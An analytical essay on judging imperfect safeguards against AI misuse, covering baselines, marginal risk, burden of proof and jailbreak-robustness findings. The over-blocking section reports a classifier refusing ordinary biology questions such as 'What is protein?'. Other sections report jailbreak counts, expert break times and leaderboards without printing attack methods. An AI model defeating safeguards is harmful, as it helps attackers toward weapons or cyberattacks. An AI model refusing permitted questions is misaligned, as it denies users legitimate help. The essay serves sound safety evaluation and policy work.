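# Judging imperfect safeguards on dangerous AI capabilities: the standard of comparison and the burden of proof

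## What is being judged, and against what

AI developers put safeguards on advanced models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. A safeguard is any measure that makes such misuse harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, concludes that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts. Someone therefore has to decide whether a safeguard that stops most but not all misuse is adequate.

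Whether an imperfect safeguard is acceptable depends on what the decision-maker compares the safeguarded model with, and on who bears the burden of proof. The judgment can have significant consequences. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model developed by Anthropic, over a jailbreak (a way of using a model that defeats its safeguards), as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for nearly three weeks.

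### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm. Some of the best public evidence for such abilities comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, of December 2025, describes an experiment in which people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's performance at a harmful task over the other tools available. A feasible protocol is still far from a weapon, but the institute also found that novices with a language model could succeed at hard tasks in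 a real laboratory.

The institute's figures rose faster in cybersecurity. The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half of them two years later. By June 2026, Anthropic's own assessment, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was that its model Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

Nearly all of these abilities are dual use, meaning that they serve both honest and dishonest purposes. A firm that scans its own code for flaws and a criminal who scans somebody else's may type the same request. Anthropic's published categories for cybersecurity requests range from debugging to ransomware, with a large group of activities in between, such as authorised break-ins to test a company's defences. Whether these activities are legitimate or harmful depends only on who is doing the work and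 with whose permission, which the text of a request seldom shows.

Dual use also explains why developers do not simply remove the dangerous knowledge. Some do filter it out of the training data. But Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body, points out that thorough filtering would ruin a model for much of medicine and security work, and that a model can piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material anyway. Most of the protection therefore comes from safeguards around a model that still has the capability.

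### The main kinds of safeguard

Developers rely mainly on four kinds of safeguard. The most familiar is the trained refusal. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, then reward it for declining similar ones. This learned habit is stored in the model's parameters, so it is fragile in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques strip refusals from such models cheaply.

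Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block exchanges that look harmful. Running a second system over every conversation costs money, so developers economise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one, which judges the model's answer in the context of the whole conversation. The predecessor system judged answers in isolation, which left gaps.

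Developers can limit who may use a model, or which version they may use. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Developers can also verify users' identity or release a model in stages.

Finally, monitoring means searching usage for signs of misuse, often after it has happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, classes monitoring as a means of detection and escalation. Unlike the other three safeguards, it therefore reduces risk only if an alarm promptly leads to action, such as a human review or the loss of access.

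*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also counts the tests that developers run before release as safeguards, because the results shape the conditions under which developers release the model. These tests matter a great deal as evidence, but they don't stop attackers by themselves.

Developers stack these measures, a strategy known as defence in depth. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attack succeeds only where the holes line up. Suppose a model's training fails to stop one harmful request in ten, and a classifier also misses one in ten. If the failures are independent, only one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. But an attacker deliberately looks for an approach that defeats both layers,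 and if he finds one, the second layer adds little protection.

Testers can examine whether layers fail together. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing each measure alone and all of them combined, since measures that work well separately can still leave a weakness where they meet. OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute test its safeguards against biological misuse this way, by switching off selected measures and probing what remained.

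A safeguard can also fail by blocking people who mean no harm. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, a zone it calls the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more honest users. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, with sometimes absurd results. The day after the launch, a reporter asked the model "What is protein?" and the question triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. It still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A developer can nearly always make a safeguard stricter by blocking more harmless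 requests, so "it could have blocked more" is true of almost any safeguard that leaves a model useful.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, such as most of the help with cyberattacks that the safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic also distinguishes narrow jailbreaks that reach only into the safety margin, and so yield something that was probably harmless, from those that yield a specific piece of real harm. Breadth matters because a serious attack usually takes many steps, and someone who gets help with one step still has to manage the rest alone or find a new jailbreak for each.

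Cunningham and colleagues used eight target queries, and counted an attack as universal only if it drew answers to all eight in detail comparable to what an undefended model would give. More than 1,700 hours of attempts produced no such attack. This is a strong result by this definition, but an attack that obtained full answers to seven of the eight queries would not have counted against it.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined up to October 2025. In 2026 its experts found one for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic reported at the end of June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it thought somebody eventually was likely to.

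If every system can eventually be jailbroken, the effort required is a better measure of a safeguard than whether a jailbreak exists. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, both with safeguards against biological misuse. A yes-or-no test would give both the same score, but an expert needed only ten minutes and an already public weakness to defeat one, and more than seven hours and a new method to defeat the other.

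Even effort is only a proxy for harm. The institute warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the answer may be wrong or too difficult for the novice who asked to understand. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues criticize safeguard tests as a patchwork that is hard to connect to real decisions. They propose using the measured effort as an input to a model of how much harm would follow.

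### Four questions

Suppose that all this testing has been as good as it can be. People may still disagree about whether the safeguard is adequate, because that word covers four separate questions:

1. What is the baseline, the situation with which we compare the safeguarded model?
2. How much risk above that baseline is acceptable?
3. Who bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is too weak?
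4. What is the standard of proof, that is, how confident must the decision-maker be before the burden counts as met?

The choice of baseline can change a verdict even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity includes the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have ranked as severe. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Possible baselines include a world without modern AI (the pre-AI baseline) and today's world, with the AI models that attackers can already use (the post-AI baseline). Marginal risk is the difference between expected harm with the new model and expected harm in the baseline.

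People who agree on the baseline can still disagree about how much added risk is acceptable. Two officials may both believe that a model will add one successful attack every ten years, but only one of them may find this acceptable in exchange for better medicine and software. Testing the safeguards could not settle their dispute, because it is about values. The Frontier Model Forum says that its members, after applying their safeguards, judge whether the residual risk (the risk that remains) is acceptable, and that the answer depends partly on "the broader risk landscape". Their judgment therefore involves a baseline as well as a tolerance for risk.

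The burden and standard of proof matter when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is. For example, testers spent 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the developer must prove that its safeguards hold, a critic can reply that real attackers may spend 17,000 hours. But on the same evidence, a critic who must prove that the safeguards fail has to produce a jailbreak, and he has none. How much testing is enough depends on the standard of proof. A decision-maker who only needs to think safety more likely than not will require less testing than one who wants to be 99% sure.

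In an actual dispute, these questions come up together. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued, within a few paragraphs, that the model's risks were comparable to those of models already in use (a baseline), that one narrow jailbreak should not be cause for a recall (a level of acceptable risk), and that the government had offered only verbal evidence (a matter of proof). A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

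### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps distinguish the questions. Suppose 100 people a year want to carry out a certain kind of attack, and 1% of them succeed with pre-AI tools and 2% with the AI models already available. A developer then builds a more capable model. If it releases the model without safeguards, 10% succeed; with safeguards, 2.5% do. Attackers can still use the older tools in every case. For simplicity, each success does the same amount of harm and the number of attackers stays at 100.

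The expected successes per year are then 1, 2, 10 and 2.5. The table compares the safeguarded model with each alternative, and its last column applies a tolerance of one extra success a year.

| Compared with | Expected successes there | Safeguarded model (2.5) | Within a tolerance of one extra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero harm | 0 | 2.5 more | No |
| Pre-AI baseline | 1 | 1.5 more | No |
| Post-AI baseline | 2 | 0.5 more | Yes |
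| Same model without safeguards | 10 | 7.5 fewer | Yes |

The same safeguards on the same model fail in the first two rows and pass in the last two. The result also depends on the tolerance. If no extra success is acceptable, the safeguards pass only in the bottom row, and if two are acceptable, they fail only in the top row.

The bottom row can mislead because it measures how much the safeguards achieve, not how the release affects the world. The safeguards prevent seven and a half of the eight successes that the unguarded model would add to the post-AI baseline. If the developer had built a model with which 20% of attackers succeed without safeguards, and had held them to the same 2.5%, the row would show 17.5 fewer successes, even though nobody would be safer.

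In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3% as a baseline and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Under the same assumption about AI, it was 0.4% if companies adopted measures against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. One could correctly report either that these precautions remove about nine-tenths of the increase or that they leave the risk a third above the baseline. The figures are judgements about hypothetical cases, and the 0.4% depends partly on DNA screening, so the whole reduction cannot be credited to AI safeguards.

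The invented example also assumes that everyone knows the figure of 2.5, but in practice nobody would. Suppose the tests show only that successes with the safeguarded model will lie between 2 and 6, and the regulator will accept one more than the post-AI baseline, which makes the limit 3. The developer cannot prove that the model stays within the limit, and the regulator cannot prove that it exceeds it. The model will therefore be released if the regulator bears the burden of proof, but not if the developer does. If better tests made it 80% likely that the true figure is 3 or less, the developer would meet its burden under a standard of "more likely than not" but not under a standard of 95%.

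## Perfection as the standard

The strictest standard for a safeguard is perfection, but people who demand it may want different things. Some want nobody ever to carry out the attack in question. Others want the new model to leave the world no more dangerous than before. Still others want no jailbreak ever to succeed.

In the worked example, two of the 100 would-be attackers succeed each year with AI models that already exist, and 2.5 succeed once the developer releases its safeguarded model. Even if perfect safeguards kept attackers from getting any help from the new model, two attacks a year would still succeed, because attackers could still use the existing models. A regulator who insisted on zero successful attacks would therefore have to reject even a model that helped nobody do harm. A standard of no added harm is at least possible to meet, since it would require the developer to reduce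 successful attacks from 2.5 a year to 2.

A demand for no jailbreaks concerns whether a safeguard can be bypassed, which is different from how much harm the model adds. After the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw as the jailbroken model had. If that is right (and Anthropic was not a neutral tester), the jailbreak was real but gave attackers nothing new. A model can also add harm without a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without the tester having to bypass anything.

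### The argument for strictness

The demand for no jailbreaks still has a serious argument behind it:

1. A single successful misuse could be catastrophic and irreversible.
2. Attackers look for the weakest point, so a safeguard that nearly always works will still fail against someone who keeps trying.
3. A public model faces so many attackers that one of them will find the weak point.
4. Therefore a developer should not release a model with a dangerous capability unless nobody can jailbreak it.

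Premise 1 holds best for biology, because nobody can call back a contagious pathogen once it spreads. Companies recover from most cyberattacks by restoring their systems and fixing the flaw, though an attack on a hospital or a power grid may kill people first. Even in biology, the premise supports a low tolerance for risk, not zero tolerance. If any chance of an irreversible catastrophe ruled out an option, it would also rule out withholding the model, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts saw some risk of a major epidemic even in their baseline. The size of the possible loss does justify asking for more certainty before a release than for an ordinary product.

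Premise 2 explains why a high average block rate can be too reassuring. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent ones. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and after 500 attempts it is more than 99%. A real attacker also learns from his failures, which raises his odds further. But a developer who monitors usage may ban him after twenty tries, and one harmful answer falls far short of a completed attack. So the premise is a good reason to judge a safeguard by the best attack against it instead of the average one.

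As for premise 3, Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one user in a million seriously tries to break it, that is hundreds of attackers, and any of them can publish a method that works. The developer of a closed model can then block the method, so the damage depends on how fast the developer reacts. Nobody can block it on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so premise 3 matters much more for such models.

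Together, premises 2 and 3 imply that somebody will eventually jailbreak any public model. Anthropic largely agrees. It suspects that no developer can achieve perfect resistance today, and it argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The argument therefore amounts to a case for banning the public release of models with dangerous capabilities. A ban may be the right policy for some capabilities, but its defenders have to show that it does better than the alternatives, and the premises don't establish that.

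### The nirvana objection

The economist Harold Demsetz gave the classic objection to standards of this kind in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He criticised economists who called a real market inefficient because it fell short of a textbook ideal, without asking whether any real alternative would do better. He called this the "nirvana" approach and listed three fallacies that it encourages: the grass is greener, the free lunch, and "the people could be different" (quoted in the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2021).

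All three appear in arguments about safeguards. Someone who finds a jailbreak and concludes that the world must be safer without the model assumes that the grass is greener. Someone who wants a stricter classifier and expects it to block no additional honest users is hoping for a free lunch. Someone whose plan works only if criminals give up after the first refusal assumes that people could be different.

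Demsetz allowed an ideal as a yardstick, provided that one measures every practical option against it and picks the one that falls least short. In the worked example, where the ideal is zero attacks, releasing the model falls short by 2.5 and withholding it by 2. If harm is all that counts, Demsetz's own method therefore favours withholding the model.

A strict standard is not fallacious here, because the developer can choose not to release the model. Anthropic made that choice in April 2026, when it kept its Mythos model from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks worldwide, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A strict critic does commit the fallacy if they assume that non-release would mean zero attacks instead of two, want the model released with safeguards that nobody can build, or ignore what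 the public loses if the model is withheld.

Critics of the nirvana approach can use it too. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz of doing so in a 1967 paper on property rights, which purported to compare institutions but analysed only one. A developer makes a similar mistake if it compares release under its actual safeguards only with never releasing the model to anyone. The real alternatives include delaying release by some months, releasing the model to vetted users, and releasing it with one subject area switched off.

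Counting the benefits lost by withholding the model can reverse the ranking. Suppose that defenders who use the new model repair enough software to prevent a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Successful attacks then fall from 2.5 to about 1.9, fewer than the 2 without the model, so an imperfect safeguard meets the demand for no added harm. The figure of a quarter is invented, and a real one would be hard to establish. It would probably vary widely between fields, since defenders can repair software in days but cannot develop a vaccine that quickly.

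A further objection is displacement, the movement of attackers to less protected models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. This applies premise 2 to the whole market, so anyone who relies on that premise to demand strictness must also accept displacement. But displacement matters only when other models can give the same help. Anthropic judges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities available nowhere else. If so, attackers it refuses cannot get that help from another model, and the objection fails for the capabilities that matter most.

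Delay also has some value even if other models catch up later. The UK AI Security Institute expects the cost of building a model with any given capability to keep falling, so it doubts that anyone can ensure good safeguards on every such model. But it argues that strong safeguards on the leading models still give governments and defenders time to prepare.

### How robust safeguards are now

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested up to October 2025. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The effort the jailbreaks took varied widely, even within one model. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's attack team, gives figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The institute suggests that effort varies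 because developers build some layers of safeguards for a single category of misuse, and because a category with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying honest users.

More capable models are not automatically harder to break. Across the models in a public attack competition, the institute found little correlation between capability and robustness (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness). It attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

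The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that experts at UK AISI took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. That time may overstate how hard the safeguards are to break, because in February UK AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. Once somebody has built such a tool, the next attack may need much less of an expert's time.

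Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic public comparison in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 complete attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by experts. In July 2026, they ran all the attacks against four leading models. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cybersecurity.

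| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The zeros are impressive compared with the other two rows, but they do not show that the models are secure. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker with this toolkit would have to spend, not a sum that anyone spent without success. Even with no successes in 1,000 random draws, the true share of universal jailbreaks could be as high as about three in a thousand, at 95% confidence. The toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, so as many as about 300,000 of them could work.

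Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, though these are often the most powerful. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the UK AI Security Institute's experts had found one for its cyber safeguards. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw between the two tests. If not, the experts found a jailbreak that the fixed set of attacks missed.

0DIN, a bug-bounty firm that pays outsiders to report flaws, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The suspension of Fable 5 cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum, and the counts don't separate trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones. Still, the decline fits with evidence that expert attackers now need more time. Anthropic reports that its own staff, the US and UK governments and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to jailbreak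 Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The best safeguards have therefore become much harder to defeat, at least by known methods, while some leading models remain easy to break.

### What over-blocking costs

Developers can make safeguards somewhat more robust by blocking more requests, but this also blocks more requests from honest users. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology queries to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

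Anthropic defends the broad classifier by arguing that dangerous biology closely resembles medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic took several weeks to make the classifier separate the two more precisely. The company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, produced new training examples and retrained the system.

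Blocks then fell by 85%, which means that most of the blocks at launch were on questions that Anthropic was later willing to let the model answer, such as those about symptoms or laboratory results. The announcement gives no rate of missed harmful requests for either version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change reduced protection, or by how much. The change did not help professional biologists much, because the classifier still blocks dual-use questions, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for drug development. It has set up a verification programme that gives life scientists models with more permissive safeguards.

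Critics of over-blocking can also commit the nirvana fallacy when they judge the classifier used at launch against an ideal one. It looks terrible by that standard, but Anthropic says its alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Compared with that delay, biologists lost little, since they would have had to use a weaker model anyway, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner.

The cyber safeguards are harder to defend in this way. After the June dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but it admits that the classifier also flags more innocent coding and debugging requests. Anthropic also says the jailbreak exposed no ability that other models lacked. If so, programmers have more innocent requests flagged to block a jailbreak that added no harm. A rule against all jailbreaks is likely to produce results like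 this.

As a safeguard gets closer to perfect, the number of innocent requests it blocks tends to rise steeply. Suppose 100 of a million biology questions come from people who mean harm. A narrow classifier stops 95 of them and blocks 1% of the innocent questions, or about 10,000. A broad one stops 99 and blocks 90% of the innocent questions, or about 900,000. The broad classifier therefore blocks about 890,000 more innocent questions to stop four more harmful ones, or more than 220,000 for each. That could be worth it if one of the four would have led to an epidemic, but it would be absurd if all four askers could have found the answer in a textbook.

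### The Delaney Clause: zero risk in law

The United States has tried a zero-risk rule in food law. The Delaney Clause of 1958 barred regulators from deeming a food additive safe if it caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. Scientific witnesses had told Congress that nobody could determine a safe level for a carcinogen. Zero was attractive because it was the only limit Congress could set without estimating the harm from small doses.

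The clause applied to only some pesticide residues. GAO's *Options to Achieve a Single Regulatory Standard* (1994), a report by the audit office of Congress, illustrates this with tomatoes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could allow traces of a mildly carcinogenic pesticide on raw tomatoes and in canned ones, but it had to forbid the same pesticide in tomato paste if processing had concentrated the residue, even though people usually dilute the paste before eating it. The EPA had even approved some pesticides for raw food that it considered more carcinogenic than ones it had to keep out of processed food.

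In 1988 the EPA announced an exception for negligible risks, which in practice meant an added lifetime cancer risk of at most one in a million. Opponents sued, and in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the exception, which the EPA had used to keep four pesticides on the market. The judges held that the EPA had no discretion once tests had shown a substance causes cancer, and that only Congress could change the rule. They did not say the rule was wise, and cited a legal scholar who thought it "imprudent".

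The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. William Reilly, who headed the EPA when the appeals court ruled, had warned that more harmful pesticides might replace the low-risk ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. GAO reported that the ruling could end about 100 uses of some 30 pesticides. It also reported that some environmental and public health groups expected the opposite effect, with the bans speeding up the development of safer products. A 1994 settlement committed the EPA to strict enforcement, which could affect up to 85 pesticides and would probably ban 36 of them within two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pesticide War Cease-Fire*.

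In 1987, a National Academy of Sciences committee compared a negligible-risk standard with a zero-risk standard, in estimates that GAO quotes. A negligible-risk standard for all foods would have removed more than 90% of the estimated cancer risk from 28 pesticides in the diet. A zero-risk standard limited to cases where the Delaney Clause applied would have removed little more than half. So a more lenient rule that covered all foods could have protected people better than a zero-risk rule with narrower coverage. But the two rules differed in coverage as well as strictness, and a zero-risk rule for all foods would have removed more risk than either.

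In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and set a single standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" for them in raw and processed food. The clause still applies to other food additives.

The parallels with AI are fairly close. A no-jailbreak rule that bound only some developers would leave gaps like the one between tomatoes and tomato paste, and attackers could switch models much as Reilly feared farmers would switch pesticides. But Congress could abandon its zero-risk standard in 1996 partly because the EPA had a method for estimating small cancer risks. Nobody can yet say with comparable confidence that a given jailbreak adds a one-in-a-million risk of an epidemic. The lack of such estimates puts AI regulators closer to the position of Congress in 1958 than in 1996, and it is the best argument for strictness that the pesticide case offers.

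### Strict standards that developers can meet

A regulator who wants to be strict without demanding the impossible could require that finding a universal jailbreak take a minimum amount of effort. For example, the rule might require that a team of experts with ordinary access fail to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in 40 hours. Unlike a ban on all jailbreaks, this test distinguishes a model that experts can jailbreak in ten minutes from one that resists their attempts for a full working week.

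How strict the rule was would depend on its details. An attack that succeeds on seven requests out of eight counts as universal under the 75% threshold used by Timm and colleagues, but not for Cunningham and colleagues, who required success on all eight. The rule would also need a separate figure for each kind of misuse, because one model can be strong in biology and weak elsewhere. It would also have to let testers use automated attacks.

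FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards instead requires that none of a published set of common jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination, reliably produce usable help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues based the standard on defences that several developers already use, and two of the four models they tested withstood every attack, so it is attainable. They stress that meeting it does not guarantee security. Failing it is therefore a stronger reason to reject a model than meeting it is to approve one.

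Regulators could also grade jailbreaks instead of counting them. The Frontier Model Forum has published a first version of a framework that scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures: how much capability it adds, how widely it works, and how easily an attacker can deploy and discover it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that added capability matters most and that a zero on that measure means attackers gain nothing over existing tools, as on Anthropic's draft scale. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The forum's founders are AI developers, so outsiders should check the grades.

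However effort is measured, how much is enough depends on the attacker. A cost of $14,000 may deter a lone amateur but would hardly deter a state weapons programme. One person may also spend 40 hours on a jailbreak and then post it for everybody to use. A minimum-effort rule should therefore come with a deadline for blocking a jailbreak once the developer learns of it.

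## Marginal risk: what attackers could do without the model

A minimum-effort rule measures how hard a safeguard is to defeat, but not how much harm follows when someone defeats it. Some of that harm might have happened anyway, and marginal risk excludes it by subtracting the harm expected in the baseline.

"Marginal" risk is the difference the new model makes, which can be large or small. In the worked example, the model adds 0.5 successful attacks a year to the post-AI baseline if it has safeguards and 8 if it doesn't.

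*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk as an absolute number, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a model that doubles the success rate of an attack almost nobody attempts may do less harm than one that makes a common fraud slightly easier.

### Why subtract?

Part of the appeal of marginal risk is practical. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that it is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for calculating their probability. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *MARIA* that an organisation replacing an existing process with an AI system often cannot find out how well either one performs, since the outcomes may take years to appear or cost too much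 to establish, but it can still compare the two.

Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model still leaves uncertainty about the number of attackers and the harm they could do. Suppose expected annual harm is N × p × H, where N is the number of attackers each year, p is the chance that each succeeds and H is the harm from a success. If the model raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, its marginal risk is N × (p₁ − p₀) × H. Attackers who would never use AI drop out of the sum, but N and H remain. Experiments on people can measure uplift but not how many people want to attack. If an experiment showed that a model raises the success rate from 2% to 2.5%, that would mean half an extra success a year with 100 attackers, and 50 with 10,000.

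In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate all of these factors for nine kinds of cyberattack, starting from a baseline with little or no use of AI. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that such baselines come mainly from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, which an expert in the field then reviews. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change each factor for one of these kinds of attack. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which are the factors that the subtraction leaves in, than about the chance of success.

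In Murray and colleagues' risk models, the AI systems of the time increased total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But they used language models in place of experts for most of the estimates, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. The risk of novices starting epidemics is harder to estimate than the risk of cybercrime, because there is no record of attempts comparable to the long record of past cyberattacks.

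Measuring marginal risk also avoids blaming a model for harm that a search engine could have enabled. A language model may give accurate information about a pandemic pathogen, but so does the internet. If the answers are equally useful, blocking the model's answer protects nobody. How often this argument applies is an empirical question. It was more convincing in early 2024 than after the UK AI Security Institute's experiment with virus-recovery protocols, in which AI users did much better than people who had only the internet.

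### The six-step framework

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through the debate about open-weight models. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others urged people to judge these models by how much risk they add beyond that of closed models or older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into a procedure. Its 25 authors included academics and staff of organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

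The procedure has six steps. The authors illustrate it with software that automatically searches for security flaws:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies the misuse, how it would work, and who would attempt it with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they want to find flaws that they can exploit.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, including free ones, long before language models.
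3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies can run the same tools on their own software and fix what they find. They also pay outsiders to report flaws, and they layer their defences so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In February 2024, the authors knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the search with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether they used open models.
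5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.** Language models can also help defenders, for example by testing more of a program's code or explaining what a piece of malware does.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and would not see the balance between attack and defence change dramatically as models improved.

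They concluded that the marginal risk of open models was low for this threat. The same steps led to the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts make them of specific individuals, even on a phone. Users could easily remove the safeguards, and there were already victims. The framework therefore does not always favour release, though critics sometimes treat marginal risk as an excuse for releasing models.

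Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about cybersecurity is out of date because it relied on the assumption, identified in step 6, that the existing balance would hold. An open-weight model with the abilities that Anthropic reports for its closed model Mythos 5 could upset that balance. The conclusion may have been right in 2024, but it isn't evidence about a model released in 2026.

They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The study of biological misuse, for instance, neither described the existing risk nor provided evidence of marginal risk. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it doesn't by itself show that open models increase risk. It doesn't show that they are safe either. Someone who reads "no evidence of marginal risk" as "no marginal risk" tacitly places the burden of proof on those who warn of danger.

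Kapoor and colleagues also note that the framework covers only known threats and doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risk. It can show that a release would add half a successful attack a year, but not whether the benefits justify that.

### Which baseline?

The framework left the choice of baseline open. Analysts could compare a model with older technology, closed models, or a hypothetical alternative such as a more restricted release. This choice has mattered more as AI models have become more capable.

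In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) proposed separating pre-AI baselines, such as the technology of 2023, from post-AI baselines. They reviewed developers' safety frameworks, the published policies on which capabilities require which safeguards, and found that the frameworks did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

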